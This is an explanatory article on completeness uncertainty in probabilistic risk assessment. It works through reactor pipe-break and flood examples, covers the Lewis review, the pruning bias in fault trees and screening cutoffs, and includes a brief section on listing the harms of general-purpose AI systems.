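# Completeness uncertainty and unmodeled scenarios in probabilistic risk models

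## What a probabilistic risk assessment adds up

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complex system will fail in a way that does serious harm. Analysts list the accident scenarios they can identify, estimate the frequency and consequences of each, and add up the results. Nuclear regulators and space agencies use PRA for accidents so rare that few or none have occurred. A scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the total. Completeness uncertainty is the uncertainty that comes from risk contributors the model omits, whether analysts knew of them and left them out or never thought of them.

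The usual starting point is a definition of risk built on three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave each scenario one line in a table, with a description *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk is then the whole set of lines:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They disliked the common shorthand "probability times consequence" because it can give a rare catastrophe the same value as a frequent nuisance. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, adopted their definition. People in the field still use the shorthand because a single number is easy to compare with a safety goal.

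The definition requires a complete set of scenarios, and some later versions include this requirement in the formula. The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), an appendix to its study of the Fukushima accident, adds a subscript *c* after the closing brace. The *c* stands for "complete," meaning that the set contains all the scenarios, or at least all the important ones.

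Kaplan and Garrick paraphrased a critic of an early reactor study who argued that the list of possible scenarios is infinite, that any analysis is finite, and that the scenarios to worry about are the ones nobody thought of. They accepted this criticism of the method but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because the alternatives also carry risks and an analysis of those risks will have gaps too. They also proposed adding a line for "other" scenarios to the table. Their argument about alternatives works against someone who treats incompleteness as a decisive objection to only one option. It is weaker when one option is old and familiar and the other is new, because one list of scenarios may then be missing much more than the other.

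### A pipe breaks

A small example, using a reactor, shows where the number comes from. Its layout follows the NRC training slides *Tutorial on Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, and its inputs are invented round numbers.

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so it must stay covered with water. If a small pipe breaks and the water starts to leak away, the break is an initiating event, a disturbance that starts an accident scenario. Suppose such breaks have a frequency of 0.01 per year. This frequency is an average, so the breaks need not be evenly spaced. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a plant that loses its outside power supply with a frequency of 0.05 per year. The average gap between losses is 20 years, but two could easily occur in the same decade.

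Two safety systems can replace the lost water. The high-pressure system injects water while the reactor is still under pressure. If that fails, the operators bring the pressure down and the low-pressure system takes over. An event tree draws these possibilities as a line that forks at each system, one branch for success and one for failure. (The slides' tree has further forks for shutting the reactor down and for lowering the pressure. Assume here that both always succeed.) That leaves three paths:

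- The high-pressure system works, and the core stays covered.
- The high-pressure system fails, the low-pressure system works, and the core stays covered.
- Both systems fail, and the core suffers damage.

"Core damage" means that the fuel has lost its water and overheated so badly that its radioactive material could harm the public if it escaped the plant. The core damage frequency (CDF) is the expected number of such accidents per reactor-year (one year of running one reactor). To calculate it, analysts need a failure probability for each system. This example uses 0.01 for the high-pressure system.

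Engineers draw a fault tree for the low-pressure system, starting from the failure and working back to its causes. The system has one tank, two pumps and three valves, and it works if water can get from the tank through at least one pump and at least one valve. So it fails if the tank fails, both pumps fail, or all three valves fail. The pumps can fail separately or from a shared cause, such as the same maintenance error on both. Engineers call the second kind a common-cause failure and give it its own entry in the tree.

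Working through the ands and ors gives the minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that brings the system down, but would not if any one of them were removed.

| Cut set of the low-pressure system | Invented inputs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tank fails | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Pumps A and B fail separately | 0.02 × 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Pumps A and B fail from a common cause | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
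| Valves A, B and C fail separately | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Valves A, B and C fail from a common cause | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The probabilities add up to 0.001001, or 0.001 for all practical purposes. (Simple addition slightly overcounts the cases in which two cut sets occur together, which hardly matters when the numbers are this small.) The third path through the event tree then has a frequency of

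0.01 per year × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0000001 per year,

or 1×10⁻⁷: one core damage accident in ten million reactor-years. A real PRA does this for many initiating events and thousands of accident sequences, and the plant's CDF is the sum. Siu and colleagues collected such sums for 61 American reactor units and found values from about 4×10⁻⁶ to 1×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a median of about 5×10⁻⁵.

Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities was valid only because they had nothing in common. If both drew their water from the same tank, the break plus a failed tank would be enough for core damage, at 0.01 × 0.0001 = 1×10⁻⁶ per year, which alone is ten times the previous total. The training slides use the example of a bedroom alarm clock that fails to ring on about 2.8 percent of workdays. If a second clock runs on the same house electricity, both fail on at least 1.2 percent of workdays,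 because power cuts stop them that often. Multiplying the two clocks' failure rates would instead give fewer than 0.1 percent of workdays.

An analyst who knows about the shared tank or the shared power supply can put it in the tree and easily include it in the calculation.

### The interval around the answer

Nobody knows the inputs exactly. They come from operating records, expert judgment, and models of how often operators make mistakes. Careful analysts therefore report a range along with the CDF.

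Suppose the analysts are 90 percent sure that each of the three factors (the break frequency and the two system failure probabilities) is within a factor of three of its best estimate. If the three errors are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent interval for the product extends a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7, on either side of its best estimate. That estimate was 1×10⁻⁷, so the interval runs from 1.5×10⁻⁸ to 6.7×10⁻⁷, and its top is about 45 times its bottom.

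A probabilistic risk assessment involves two kinds of uncertainty. The first is randomness in events. Even someone who knew pump A's exact failure rate could not say whether it will start next Tuesday. The second is lack of knowledge, which is why nobody knows the exact failure rate. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) also classifies an initiating event missing from the model as lack of knowledge.

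### The flood that was not on the list

Now suppose that the pumps of both safety systems stand in the same basement, and that the river outside can fill it. A high enough flood knocks out both systems along with the reactor's normal cooling, and core damage follows without any pipe having to break. Let such a flood come once in 100,000 years on average, a frequency of 1×10⁻⁵ per year. The new total is

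1×10⁻⁷ + 1×10⁻⁵ = 1.01×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year.

The new total is 101 times the old one and 15 times the upper end of the old interval. The pipe-break scenario, which was modeled down to individual valves, accounts for about one percent of the risk.

The flood's frequency is also uncertain, and a factor of ten either way is a generous allowance. The interval for the new total then runs from roughly 1×10⁻⁶ to 1×10⁻⁴, entirely above the old one. The NRC usually compares its guidelines with the mean of the distribution, which moves even further. Siu and colleagues calculate a mean of 2.7×10⁻⁵ for a distribution with these same limits, while the mean of the pipe-break distribution is about 2×10⁻⁷.

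The example was chosen to produce this result, and a rare enough flood would have left the total inside the old interval. That interval extends 5.7×10⁻⁷ per year above the best estimate, so the flood would have to occur less than about once in 1.75 million years, which is a demanding limit for a river flood. The limit is this tight because the pipe-break path requires three unlikely events in the same accident, which makes its frequency tiny, while the flood path requires only one. Good redundant design makes the listed scenarios less frequent, and the less frequent they are, the rarer an unlisted scenario that bypasses the redundancy has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

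Better data on the pumps would not have corrected the estimate. Perfect knowledge of all three inputs would have shrunk the interval to a single point at 1×10⁻⁷, making the analysts more confident in an estimate that was just as wrong. The width of the interval accurately reflected how well the analysts knew these inputs, but the calculation did not include uncertainty about which inputs belonged in the sum.

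Suppose the plant adds a third pump to the low-pressure system and the common-cause entry stays the same. The separate-failure entry drops from 0.0004 to 0.000008, and the CDF falls by about 4×10⁻⁸ per year. That reduction is correct whether or not the model includes the flood. This is one reason to trust differences between two runs of the same model more than the totals, and Siu and colleagues make the same point about many PRA uncertainties. But the reduction is 39 percent of the total without the flood and 0.4 percent of the total with it. Someone deciding how to spend a safety budget would buy the pump based on the first percentage and a flood wall based on the second.

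Real assessments have the same gap. According to Siu and colleagues, published ranges for CDF typically represent uncertainty about the inputs and leave out contributions from scenarios outside the scope of the analysis, such as sabotage or the aging of equipment. Everett and Dezfuli (2018) are harsher in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. They write that decision makers at NASA routinely receive the probability of losing a crew as a distribution that reflects only the uncertainty in the basic events, which creates a false impression that the analysis has dealt with uncertainty. Everett and Dezfuli were proposing a remedy and had some reason to stress the problem, but Siu and colleagues concede the same omission even though they wrote to defend PRA against its critics after Fukushima. The National Research Council records that the Fukushima plant owner's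 assessments had covered only events arising inside the plant.

Defenders of PRA argue that listing scenarios systematically reveals dangers that people would otherwise miss. The first full reactor PRA, for instance, found that small pipe breaks could matter more than the large ones that plants were designed to withstand, contrary to the general opinion of the time. Defenders add that no practical method can guarantee that the list contains everything important. A PRA can be the best available way to find out what is wrong with a plant and still give a poor estimate of how often the plant will fail.

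### The same sum for an AI system

A general-purpose AI system can perform many kinds of task, including tasks its developer never specified. Familiar examples are the language models behind chat assistants and programming agents. An analyst could calculate a risk total for such a system as in the reactor example, by listing the ways it might cause harm (such as helping a criminal break into a hospital's computers, or deleting records that a user told it to sort), estimating how often each would happen and how much damage it would do, and adding up the expected damage. The analyst could also put an interval around every estimate and carry the intervals through to the total. The total and its interval would still cover only the harms on the list.

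The gap is plausibly wider for a general-purpose AI system than for a reactor. An analyst studying a pipe break can start from a drawing of the plant, which has a known number of pumps and valves, each designed for a purpose, and similar parts have been in service for years. A general-purpose system has an open set of tasks by definition, so the analyst has no complete list of uses from which to work out the misuses and failures. Everett and Dezfuli, writing about spacecraft, warn that the known causes of an accident can be a small fraction of the total, especially for new systems. Whether the same is true of AI is an empirical question. It might not be if the harms that analysts can already name are frequent or severe enough to far outweigh the ones they cannot.

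## Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

The missing flood is one of several ways in which lack of knowledge can spoil a risk total. In the 1980s two risk analysts, Vesely and Rasmuson, divided this lack of knowledge into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty, and the nuclear field still uses their division. Drouin and colleagues built the NRC's 2017 guidance around it, with these definitions:

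- Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the "input parameter values" from which analysts calculate how frequent or probable each event in the model is. An example is the probability that a certain kind of pump fails to start.
- Model uncertainty concerns some aspect of the plant that analysts could represent in several ways, "none of which is clearly more correct than another." An example is how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps fail once they lose their own cooling.
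- Completeness uncertainty comes from "risk contributors that are not accounted for in the PRA model." An example is earthquakes, at a plant whose analysts never modeled them.

### What analysts do about each

Parameter uncertainty is the easiest of the three to quantify. An analyst who doesn't know a pump's failure probability can describe her beliefs about it with a probability distribution. A computer draws one value for every input from its distribution, calculates the core damage frequency, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the uncertainty interval for the core damage frequency.

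There is one trap. In the pipe-break example, each of the two identical pumps failed with probability 0.02, so the entry for both failing separately was 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. But the analyst took both numbers from the same records. If those records make one pump look better than it is, they flatter the other pump too, so the computer has to draw a single value *p* and use it for both. The mean of the product is then

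E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p),

which is larger than 0.0004. If the analysts are 90 percent sure of *p* to within a factor of three either way (again with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the entry rises by 56 percent. If they know it only to within a factor of ten, the entry is seven times as large. Drouin and colleagues call this the state-of-knowledge correlation, and it matters to the NRC because many of its guidelines apply to the mean.

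Model uncertainty is harder to express as a distribution. Suppose engineers disagree about whether one low-pressure pump can move enough water after a pipe break or both must run. If both must run, the system's failure probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.04, and the core damage frequency rises from 1×10⁻⁷ to 4×10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, six times the top of the old interval. So model uncertainty can also put the true value far outside the reported range, but here the analysts know about the disagreement and can calculate both answers.

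Analysts usually choose one version, rerun the model with the other, and check whether the decision would change. They could instead give each version a probability and average over them, but Drouin and colleagues describe this as unusual outside a few large studies. They could also use a consensus model, which has a published basis, has passed peer review, and has been widely adopted by the relevant experts. Drouin and colleagues write that this essentially eliminates the need to address the uncertainty. Using a consensus model settles which version to use, but it adds no knowledge about how the seal behaves.

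Neither technique works on a scenario that is absent from the model, because there is no input to sample and no alternative version to run. Analysts who know about the gap can extend the model or use a bounding analysis to show that the missing piece couldn't add much to the risk. For gaps that nobody knows about, Drouin and colleagues turn to measures outside the calculation, such as safety margins.

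### Known and unknown omissions

What anyone can do about an omission therefore depends on whether they know about it. Some omissions are clearly known. For example, a plant's owner may have no earthquake model, or may have chosen not to model accidents that begin while the reactor is shut down.

Drouin and colleagues also count as a known omission a model that gives no credit to the main feedwater system, the plant's normal water supply, when something disturbs the plant. That omission makes the risk estimate too high, since the system might have prevented core damage. The example fits their definition badly, because a system that prevents accidents is hardly a "risk contributor," but it shows that simplifying a model can make the estimate too high as well as too low.

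Other cases are harder to place.

Analysts know that earthquakes can start fires, but they may leave these fires out of a model because time and money are short and they believe the contribution to risk is negligible. That belief is already a rough estimate of the contribution. If the analysts wrote the estimate down, gave it a range and added it to the total, they would have a parameter uncertainty instead of a completeness uncertainty.

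Equipment ages, but a standard reliability model assumes that a standby component fails at a constant rate. An analyst could instead use a rate that rises with age, and the choice of curve would then be a model uncertainty. Drouin and colleagues list ageing under completeness because the field has no agreed way to handle it and PRAs typically leave it out. But they also define model uncertainty by the lack of an agreed approach, so lack of agreement can't distinguish the two. A workable rule is to call it model uncertainty if analysts included some model of the effect, such as one of several disputed seal models, and completeness uncertainty if they included nothing, as with ageing.

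A risk model may account for only part of the effect of organizational factors, such as poor management of maintenance. The failure rates probably include some of the effect already, because they come from real plants with real managers. But poor maintenance also makes many components worse at the same time, and a model that treats their failures as independent leaves out this common cause.

Drouin and colleagues list mechanisms whose "potential existence has not been recognized" among the *known* omissions, in the same sentence as ageing, although a failure mode that nobody has recognized should be the plainest example of an unknown one. An earlier NRC draft of the guidance separated phenomena that nobody has recognized from factors that people have identified but cannot agree how to model, so the final version looks like an editing slip. One could defend it by supposing that a specialist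 somewhere knows about the mechanism and the plant's analysts don't, but Drouin and colleagues don't make that argument. The wording matters because, as they write, bounding works only for sources of incompleteness that people know exist, and a reader who took the list literally would try to bound something that nobody has identified.

The boundaries are loose elsewhere too. In their introduction, Drouin and colleagues say that leaving initiating events or hazards out of a PRA produces *model* uncertainty, which contradicts their definition a few pages later. They also acknowledge that no precise line separates parameter from model uncertainty, since changing a parameter can amount to a subtle change in the model. Participants at an NRC workshop on fires, earthquakes and shutdown conditions used a fourth class for uncertainty about the level of detail. It seems best to treat the classes as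 a guide to what an analyst should do next, since deciding whether ageing is a model uncertainty doesn't show how much it adds to the risk.

### Is a gap an uncertainty at all?

Drouin and colleagues write that lack of completeness is "not in and of itself an uncertainty" and is more an expression of the limits of the model's scope. This is right about known omissions. A PRA that leaves out earthquakes can give a good estimate of the core damage frequency from all other causes. Uncertainty arises when somebody uses that number as the plant's total risk, and a label stating what the number covers does much to prevent this.

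The label doesn't help with unknown omissions, because the analyst would have to write "core damage frequency from everything except the following" and could not fill in the list. She doesn't know how much of the plant's real risk falls within her model's scope, and that is an uncertainty by any ordinary standard. Drouin and colleagues partly concede this in their next sentence, where they say that limits in scope can leave people uncertain about the full spectrum of risk contributors.

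Write the total as

total risk = modeled risk + omitted risk.

The risk from omitted accident scenarios can't be negative, so if the modeled part is right, leaving them out can only make the total too low. An error in a pump's failure rate can make the total too high or too low. Widening the uncertainty interval equally on both sides would therefore be the wrong correction for omitted scenarios. Some spacecraft analysts express the gap as a completeness factor, which is modeled risk divided by total risk.

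### The Lewis review

Reactor analysts argued about unknown omissions as early as their first full PRA, the Reactor Safety Study (1975). Two years later, the NRC asked seven experts with widely differing views on nuclear safety, chaired by Harold Lewis, to review it. The *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the study's method but strongly criticized its execution.

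The reviewers agreed that nobody can list every accident, but thought it superficial to dismiss an analysis on that ground alone. They cared whether the analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that the omitted contributions to risk were small. They called a contribution significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

The reviewers then asked whether the study's team had known enough engineering to list every significant accident sequence, and whether it had stopped calculating too soon. The second question arose because the team had selected a relatively small number of sequences from an impossibly large number and dropped the rest, maintaining that these together contributed little. The reviewers saw no reason to doubt this but had not checked it.

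The reviewers were firmer about hazards the team had considered and dismissed, and were "unconvinced" that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed negligibly to the risk. The team had also examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated probability of a certain core melt accident by a factor of ten, but many other reactors in 1975 lacked one. An accident that analysts can reasonably neglect at one plant may therefore matter at another. The reviewers thought the study's stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small, partly for statistical reasons, but could not offer a better number.

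The group was divided over accidents that nobody had identified. In the three years since the study's publication, nobody had found a new accident sequence that would double or triple its estimate. Reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years, so precursors of unlisted accidents might have begun to appear, but the reviewers knew of none, with the possible exception of the fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Some concluded that unlisted accidents might multiply the estimate by a small factor at most, not by ten or more. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up." One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the total probability of known *and* unknown accidents was well below the limit set by experience.

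The absence of core melts was weak evidence for the optimists. The study's predicted frequency was less than a hundred times below what operating experience could rule out. Suppose it was fifty times below, so that the listed accidents would have caused an average of 0.02 core melts over the whole record. If unlisted accidents were ten times as frequent as listed ones, the expected number of melts would rise to 0.22, and the chance of seeing none would still be e^−0.22, or about 80 percent. A record without melts was therefore likely whether the list was nearly complete or missing ten-elevenths of the risk. The shortage of forerunners was better evidence for the optimists, because near misses should be much more common than melts. But that evidence depends on people recognizing forerunners, and the reviewers cautioned that any others had "so far escaped recognition."

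The Electric Power Research Institute, which the utilities fund, was more confident. Its reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, judged that the study was too optimistic by less than a factor of four at most, and that its results were most likely quite pessimistic. The institute had an interest in that answer, but a factor of four is not far from what the more optimistic reviewers had allowed for. Neither estimate can be much more reliable than the evidence about unlisted accidents, which was thin in 1978.

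### A line for everything else

Kaplan and Garrick add a line for "other" scenarios to the table's first N lines, and line N + 1 needs a probability just as the others do. The table then covers every accident, because any accident not on the first N lines falls under "other".

This is bookkeeping, but it improves the argument. A critic now has to claim that the number on the last line is too low, not merely that something is missing, and both sides can then bring evidence. The number also goes into the total, so a decision maker sees it instead of an unstated zero. In the terms of the NRC guidance, the proposal turns a completeness uncertainty into a parameter uncertainty.

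This parameter is hard to estimate because it has no fault tree behind it. The low-pressure system's failure probability was calculated from those of a tank, some pumps and some valves, and an analyst who doubted it could test a valve. "Other" has no components to test. It also has no definite consequence, so one line has to cover everything from a nuisance to a catastrophe. Analysts could use a separate "other" line for each level of damage, but they would then have to estimate several numbers instead of one.

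Operating experience puts an upper bound on the frequency of the missing scenarios, but for rare accidents that bound is very high. If reactors have run for 300 reactor-years without a core melt, the record rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only frequencies above about 0.01 per reactor-year (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). That is 200 times the median core damage frequency that Siu and colleagues collected for American reactors. If an analyst entered this bound on the last line of the table, it would be far larger than every other entry. An analyst who wanted a lower number would have to justify it another way, most obviously by asking experts how much they think the list has missed.

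### The car that would not start

Psychologists had tested how well people make this kind of judgment, using a machine much more familiar than a reactor. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. The trees in the study had between four and eight main branches. One version had seven:

- insufficient battery charge
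- a defective starting system
- a defective ignition system
- a defective fuel system
- other engine problems
- mischief or vandalism
- all other problems

Each branch had more specific causes under it. Participants imagined 100 cases of a car that won't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Other participants did the same with a pruned tree that lacked three of the main branches. The pruned tree kept the "All other problems" branch, so participants could still assign every cause to a branch.

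Comparing the two groups' answers shows how much people overlooked. In a hypothetical example, people with the full tree assign 30 cases to the three branches that the pruned tree omits and 10 to "all other problems." People with the pruned tree should then assign 40 to "all other problems." If they assign only 20, they have spread the other 20 over the branches they can see, which makes the missing causes look half as important as they should and the visible ones more important than they are.

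Students and experienced mechanics alike moved too little probability to "all other problems." The mechanics surely knew that cars have ignition systems, but they failed to use enough of what they knew when the diagram left it out.

Later researchers called this the pruning bias and looked for its cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations, which were availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the diagram brings only its own branches to mind. Ambiguity means that a person who isn't sure where a cause belongs may put it under a visible branch. Credibility is trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. Russo and Kolzow saw availability as the broad threat. Risk analysts can reduce ambiguity by writing clearer labels,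 and can counter misplaced trust by warning readers that a list is incomplete, but they can't easily make themselves think of what doesn't come to mind. In the experiments reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew the domain better were more accurate and less biased, but even they did not adjust fully for the missing branches.

The bias may not be the same size in a reactor PRA. Participants had to divide 100 cases among the branches, so every case they gave to "all other problems" had to come from another branch. A PRA analyst adds the last line without reducing the others. She can also deliberately think about what is missing, but when Fischhoff and colleagues asked some participants to consider how complete the tree was and what it left out, those participants became only somewhat more sensitive to the omissions.

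In another respect the analyst's task is harder, because the last line of a reactor's table also has to cover accidents that no living engineer could name. The branches missing from the car tree were ordinary faults that a participant could have named if asked. If people give too little weight to causes they know about but haven't been shown, they probably also give too little to causes they have never heard of.

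So an "other" probability estimated by the people who wrote the list is probably too low. Outsiders wouldn't be attached to the list, but they can show the same bias if they read it first, so they should write down their own causes before seeing it. A better-supported estimate would start from earlier lists for similar machines and count how many of the later failures were on them.

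## Screening scenarios out of a risk model

Analysts never build an event tree for most of the hazards they think of. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) keeps a catalogue of about 68 external hazards, which are dangers that reach a plant from outside, such as storms and industrial explosions. *Screening and Prioritization of External Hazards*, EPRI's guide for utilities, calls detailed modeling of all 68 impractical. Analysts therefore screen the list, which means excluding from detailed modeling any hazard, event or failure mode that they judge impossible, irrelevant or negligible. Each exclusion creates a known omission, and someone has to show that it is small. Drouin and colleagues explain how to do this in Stage C of the NRC guidance.

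### Ruling out a flood without numbers

Take the riverside reactor again. Suppose its pump rooms now have watertight doors and its owner has a much fuller PRA, with a core damage frequency of 1×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The PRA still leaves out river floods. The owner wants to inspect some safety equipment less often, including the doors, and has to show the NRC that the missing floods don't matter to that decision. (All the numbers for this plant are inventions.)

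The first step is qualitative. Drouin and colleagues give these examples of acceptable grounds for dropping a hazard:

- It neither forces the reactor to shut down nor affects equipment that would control an accident.
- It can't occur close enough to the plant to affect it, whatever its magnitude.
- It wouldn't cause core damage within the period that the model covers, such as 24 hours, or later, even if nobody took extra measures after that period.
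- The analysis of another hazard already includes it.

Analysts can easily screen out avalanches for a plant in a desert. They keep a river flood in the model if it can reach the plant and drown the pumps, and no other part of the model covers it. They are supposed to walk through the plant to confirm such judgments. They also can't screen out an accident just because operators would probably bring it under control; they have to calculate the chance that the operators fail.

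Drouin and colleagues don't accept excluding a hazard on the ground that the plant meets its design basis, the set of conditions its engineers had to design for, which includes a flood of a certain height. The hazard's core damage frequency might still prove too high to ignore once someone calculates it.

The design basis specifies a flood that the plant must survive, but not how often the river rises higher or what happens when it does. A plant could meet its design basis even if the river topped its flood wall once in 20,000 years and flooded every pump when it did. Its core damage frequency from floods alone would then be 5×10⁻⁵ per year, about the median total for American reactors.

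EPRI's guide is more lenient. It lets analysts drop a hazard if its "maximum credible intensity" lies within that of another hazard the plant is already designed for, such as the design-basis tornado. This is safe if the hazard cannot exceed that maximum, which depends on how the analysts decided what was credible. The guide also lets them drop a hazard that develops slowly enough for people to finish protecting the plant "with high confidence." That confidence is a judgment about human reliability, and analysts should quantify it just as they should quantify a rescue by the operators.

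### Three kinds of estimate

The flood now needs a number. Drouin and colleagues describe three kinds of estimate, which differ in how pessimistic they are.

A bounding analysis combines the worst credible outcome with the highest credible likelihood. Suppose the river could reach the plant's ground level at most once in 5,000 years, and assume that every such flood destroys the core. The upper bound on core damage frequency from flooding is then 2×10⁻⁴ per year, twenty times the total in the PRA. If the bound had been tiny, analysts could have screened out the flood without studying the doors.

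A bounding analysis has to cover the whole range of a hazard. For a model that lacks pipe breaks, studying breaks between 8 and 24 inches isn't enough, because a smaller or larger break could be worse. Drouin and colleagues also define a credible outcome as one that relevant experts can believe and that has a sound technical basis, so the bound covers only outcomes that experts already recognize.

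A conservative analysis only has to give a higher answer than a best estimate would. Suppose floods reach the pump-room doors at most once in 50,000 years, and an engineer pessimistically assumes a one-in-five chance that the doors leak. The conservative estimate of core damage frequency is then 2×10⁻⁵ × 0.2 = 4×10⁻⁶ per year.

A realistic but limited analysis uses best estimates and adds detail only where the screening decision requires it. A hydrologist now puts floods at door height at 1×10⁻⁵ per year, and tests of similar doors suggest a 5 percent chance of leaking. Multiplying the two gives 5×10⁻⁷ per year, 400 times lower than the bounding estimate for the same river.

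According to Drouin and colleagues, analysts may have to make their estimate for an item less pessimistic, step by step, until it falls below the cutoff. This saves work, but mistakes that make the estimate too low are more likely to go unnoticed, because analysts can stop once it is below the cutoff and have to look again only if it is above.

### The cutoffs

American analysts take many of their screening cutoffs from a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) publish jointly. The latest edition found, *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (ASME, 2024), makes only minimal changes to the 2022 edition. *A Review of ASME/ANS PRA Standard 2022 with Focus on Fire PRA* (Jung, Jin and Kang, 2024) notes that the 2009 edition was still the one endorsed by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission.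 *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV* (Fiely, Gaussa et al., 2026) still uses the 2009 criteria.

The table gives the main cutoffs. All but the last row are examples from Drouin and colleagues, who discuss them alongside the 2009 standard. The last row is the general rule from the 2022 edition, as Jung and colleagues reproduce it. A "large early release" is, roughly, the escape of a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate. A "train" is one of the parallel sets of equipment in a safety system.

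| Item | Cutoff | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | Below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year | Also below 10% of the core damage frequency from internal events; core damage requires at least two trains to fail independently of the event |
| Initiating event | Below 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year | Also below 1% of that frequency; the event doesn't damage the core directly, or breach or bypass the containment |
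| Initiating event | Below 10⁻⁸ per year | None |
| External hazard | Core damage frequency below 10⁻⁶ per year | Demonstrably conservative analysis |
| External hazard | Hazard frequency below 10⁻⁵ per year and chance of core damage, if it occurs, below 0.1 | Demonstrably conservative analysis |
| Any contributor (2022) | Below 1% of its group, or below 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year for core damage and 10⁻⁹ for large early release | All dropped items together come to no more than 5% of the group |

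The two rows for external hazards apply to a hazard at the magnitude in the plant's design basis. Drouin and colleagues warn that being rare at that magnitude isn't enough to screen out the hazard, because a smaller and more frequent version might add more risk. If a 100-year flood can push the core damage frequency over the cutoff, analysts can't drop external floods as a class.

Organizations can agree that hazards should be screened without agreeing on a cutoff. In a report on external hazards, the OECD found a wide variety of screening criteria in current practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats hazard identification and screening as steps that come before design, according to EPRI's summary of the agency's 2021 safety guide.

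The hypothetical river flood fails the 2009 test because its conservative estimate of 4×10⁻⁶ is above the limit. The best estimate of 5×10⁻⁷ doesn't count because the test calls for a conservative analysis. The owner could still use the conservative estimate in the application if adding it clearly didn't change the decision. The closer the plant's total is to the NRC's acceptance guidelines, the more convincing that argument has to be.

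If the flood does matter to the decision, the owner can either upgrade the PRA with a detailed flood model that follows the endorsed standard or narrow the application by leaving the watertight doors out of the new inspection schedule. With the narrower application, the plant would still have an unmodeled flood risk, but the owner's change would no longer affect it.

If a hazard has no endorsed standard, the owner can submit the rough analysis itself. This is practical, but the hazards with the least developed methods can then get the least detailed models.

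A deliberately high estimate is also misleading if people later use it to rank risks. The flood's 4×10⁻⁶ would look like a large share of the plant's risk next to realistic estimates for pipe breaks, and could draw money away from a more serious problem. Drouin and colleagues therefore recommend such estimates mainly for showing that a contribution is small.

### Fifty small omissions

Many exclusions can each be reasonable and still add up to a large gap. In a model with a core damage frequency of 1×10⁻⁵, an accident sequence that contributes just under 1×10⁻⁷ is just under 1 percent of the total. Suppose the analysts drop fifty such sequences:

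50 × 1×10⁻⁷ = 5×10⁻⁶ per reactor-year.

The screened-out scenarios together carry half as much risk as the model contains, so the completeness factor is 1×10⁻⁵ / 1.5×10⁻⁵, or about two thirds. An analyst could also omit this much risk by splitting one large sequence into fifty small ones and screening out each of them.

Drouin and colleagues prevent this with a cumulative limit of 5 percent, which takes precedence over the individual limit. In this example, everything the analysts drop must total less than 5×10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, so fifty items must average less than 1×10⁻⁸ each. If the estimates are right, screening alone can't push the completeness factor below 1/1.05, or about 95 percent, but the limit doesn't cover hazards that nobody listed.

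The problem is smaller when the cutoff applies to initiating events, because most initiating events don't lead to core damage. If the remaining safety systems failed one time in a hundred, fifty dropped events at 1×10⁻⁷ per year each would add only 5×10⁻⁸ per year to the core damage frequency. The table therefore lists stricter criteria for events that damage the core directly.

### Meteorites and a very safe reactor

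A cutoff that is negligible for an old plant can be large relative to a new plant's risk. Fiely and colleagues give the example of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, whose core damage frequency from internal events is about 4×10⁻⁷ per year. An external hazard at the old cutoff of 1×10⁻⁶ would be more than twice that, and would add almost half to the plant's reported total of about 2.2×10⁻⁶, which includes fires, floods and earthquakes. The NRC therefore expects analysts to scale the cutoff to the plant's baseline risk, and Fiely and colleagues use 1×10⁻⁸. Guidance from Sandia National Laboratories on advanced light-water reactors also calls for lower cutoffs, and for checks that the dropped items stay insignificant in total.

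Fiely and colleagues divided meteorites into 17 size classes and estimated how often each class would produce a damaging blast at a given site. Sixteen of the classes are below 1×10⁻⁸ per year, so an analyst who screened them one at a time could drop them all, even though together they add up to about 3.5×10⁻⁸ per year. The remaining class, objects 25 to 50 meters across, brings the total above 6×10⁻⁸ per year.

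Even this total might be too low. Objects more than 1.5 kilometers across hit the Earth about 7×10⁻⁷ times a year. Fiely and colleagues count only the hits within 1,350 kilometers of the plant, though they acknowledge that the damage could be worldwide. If every hit by an object this large wrecked the reactor, wherever on Earth it landed, these meteorites would contribute more than the internal events do.

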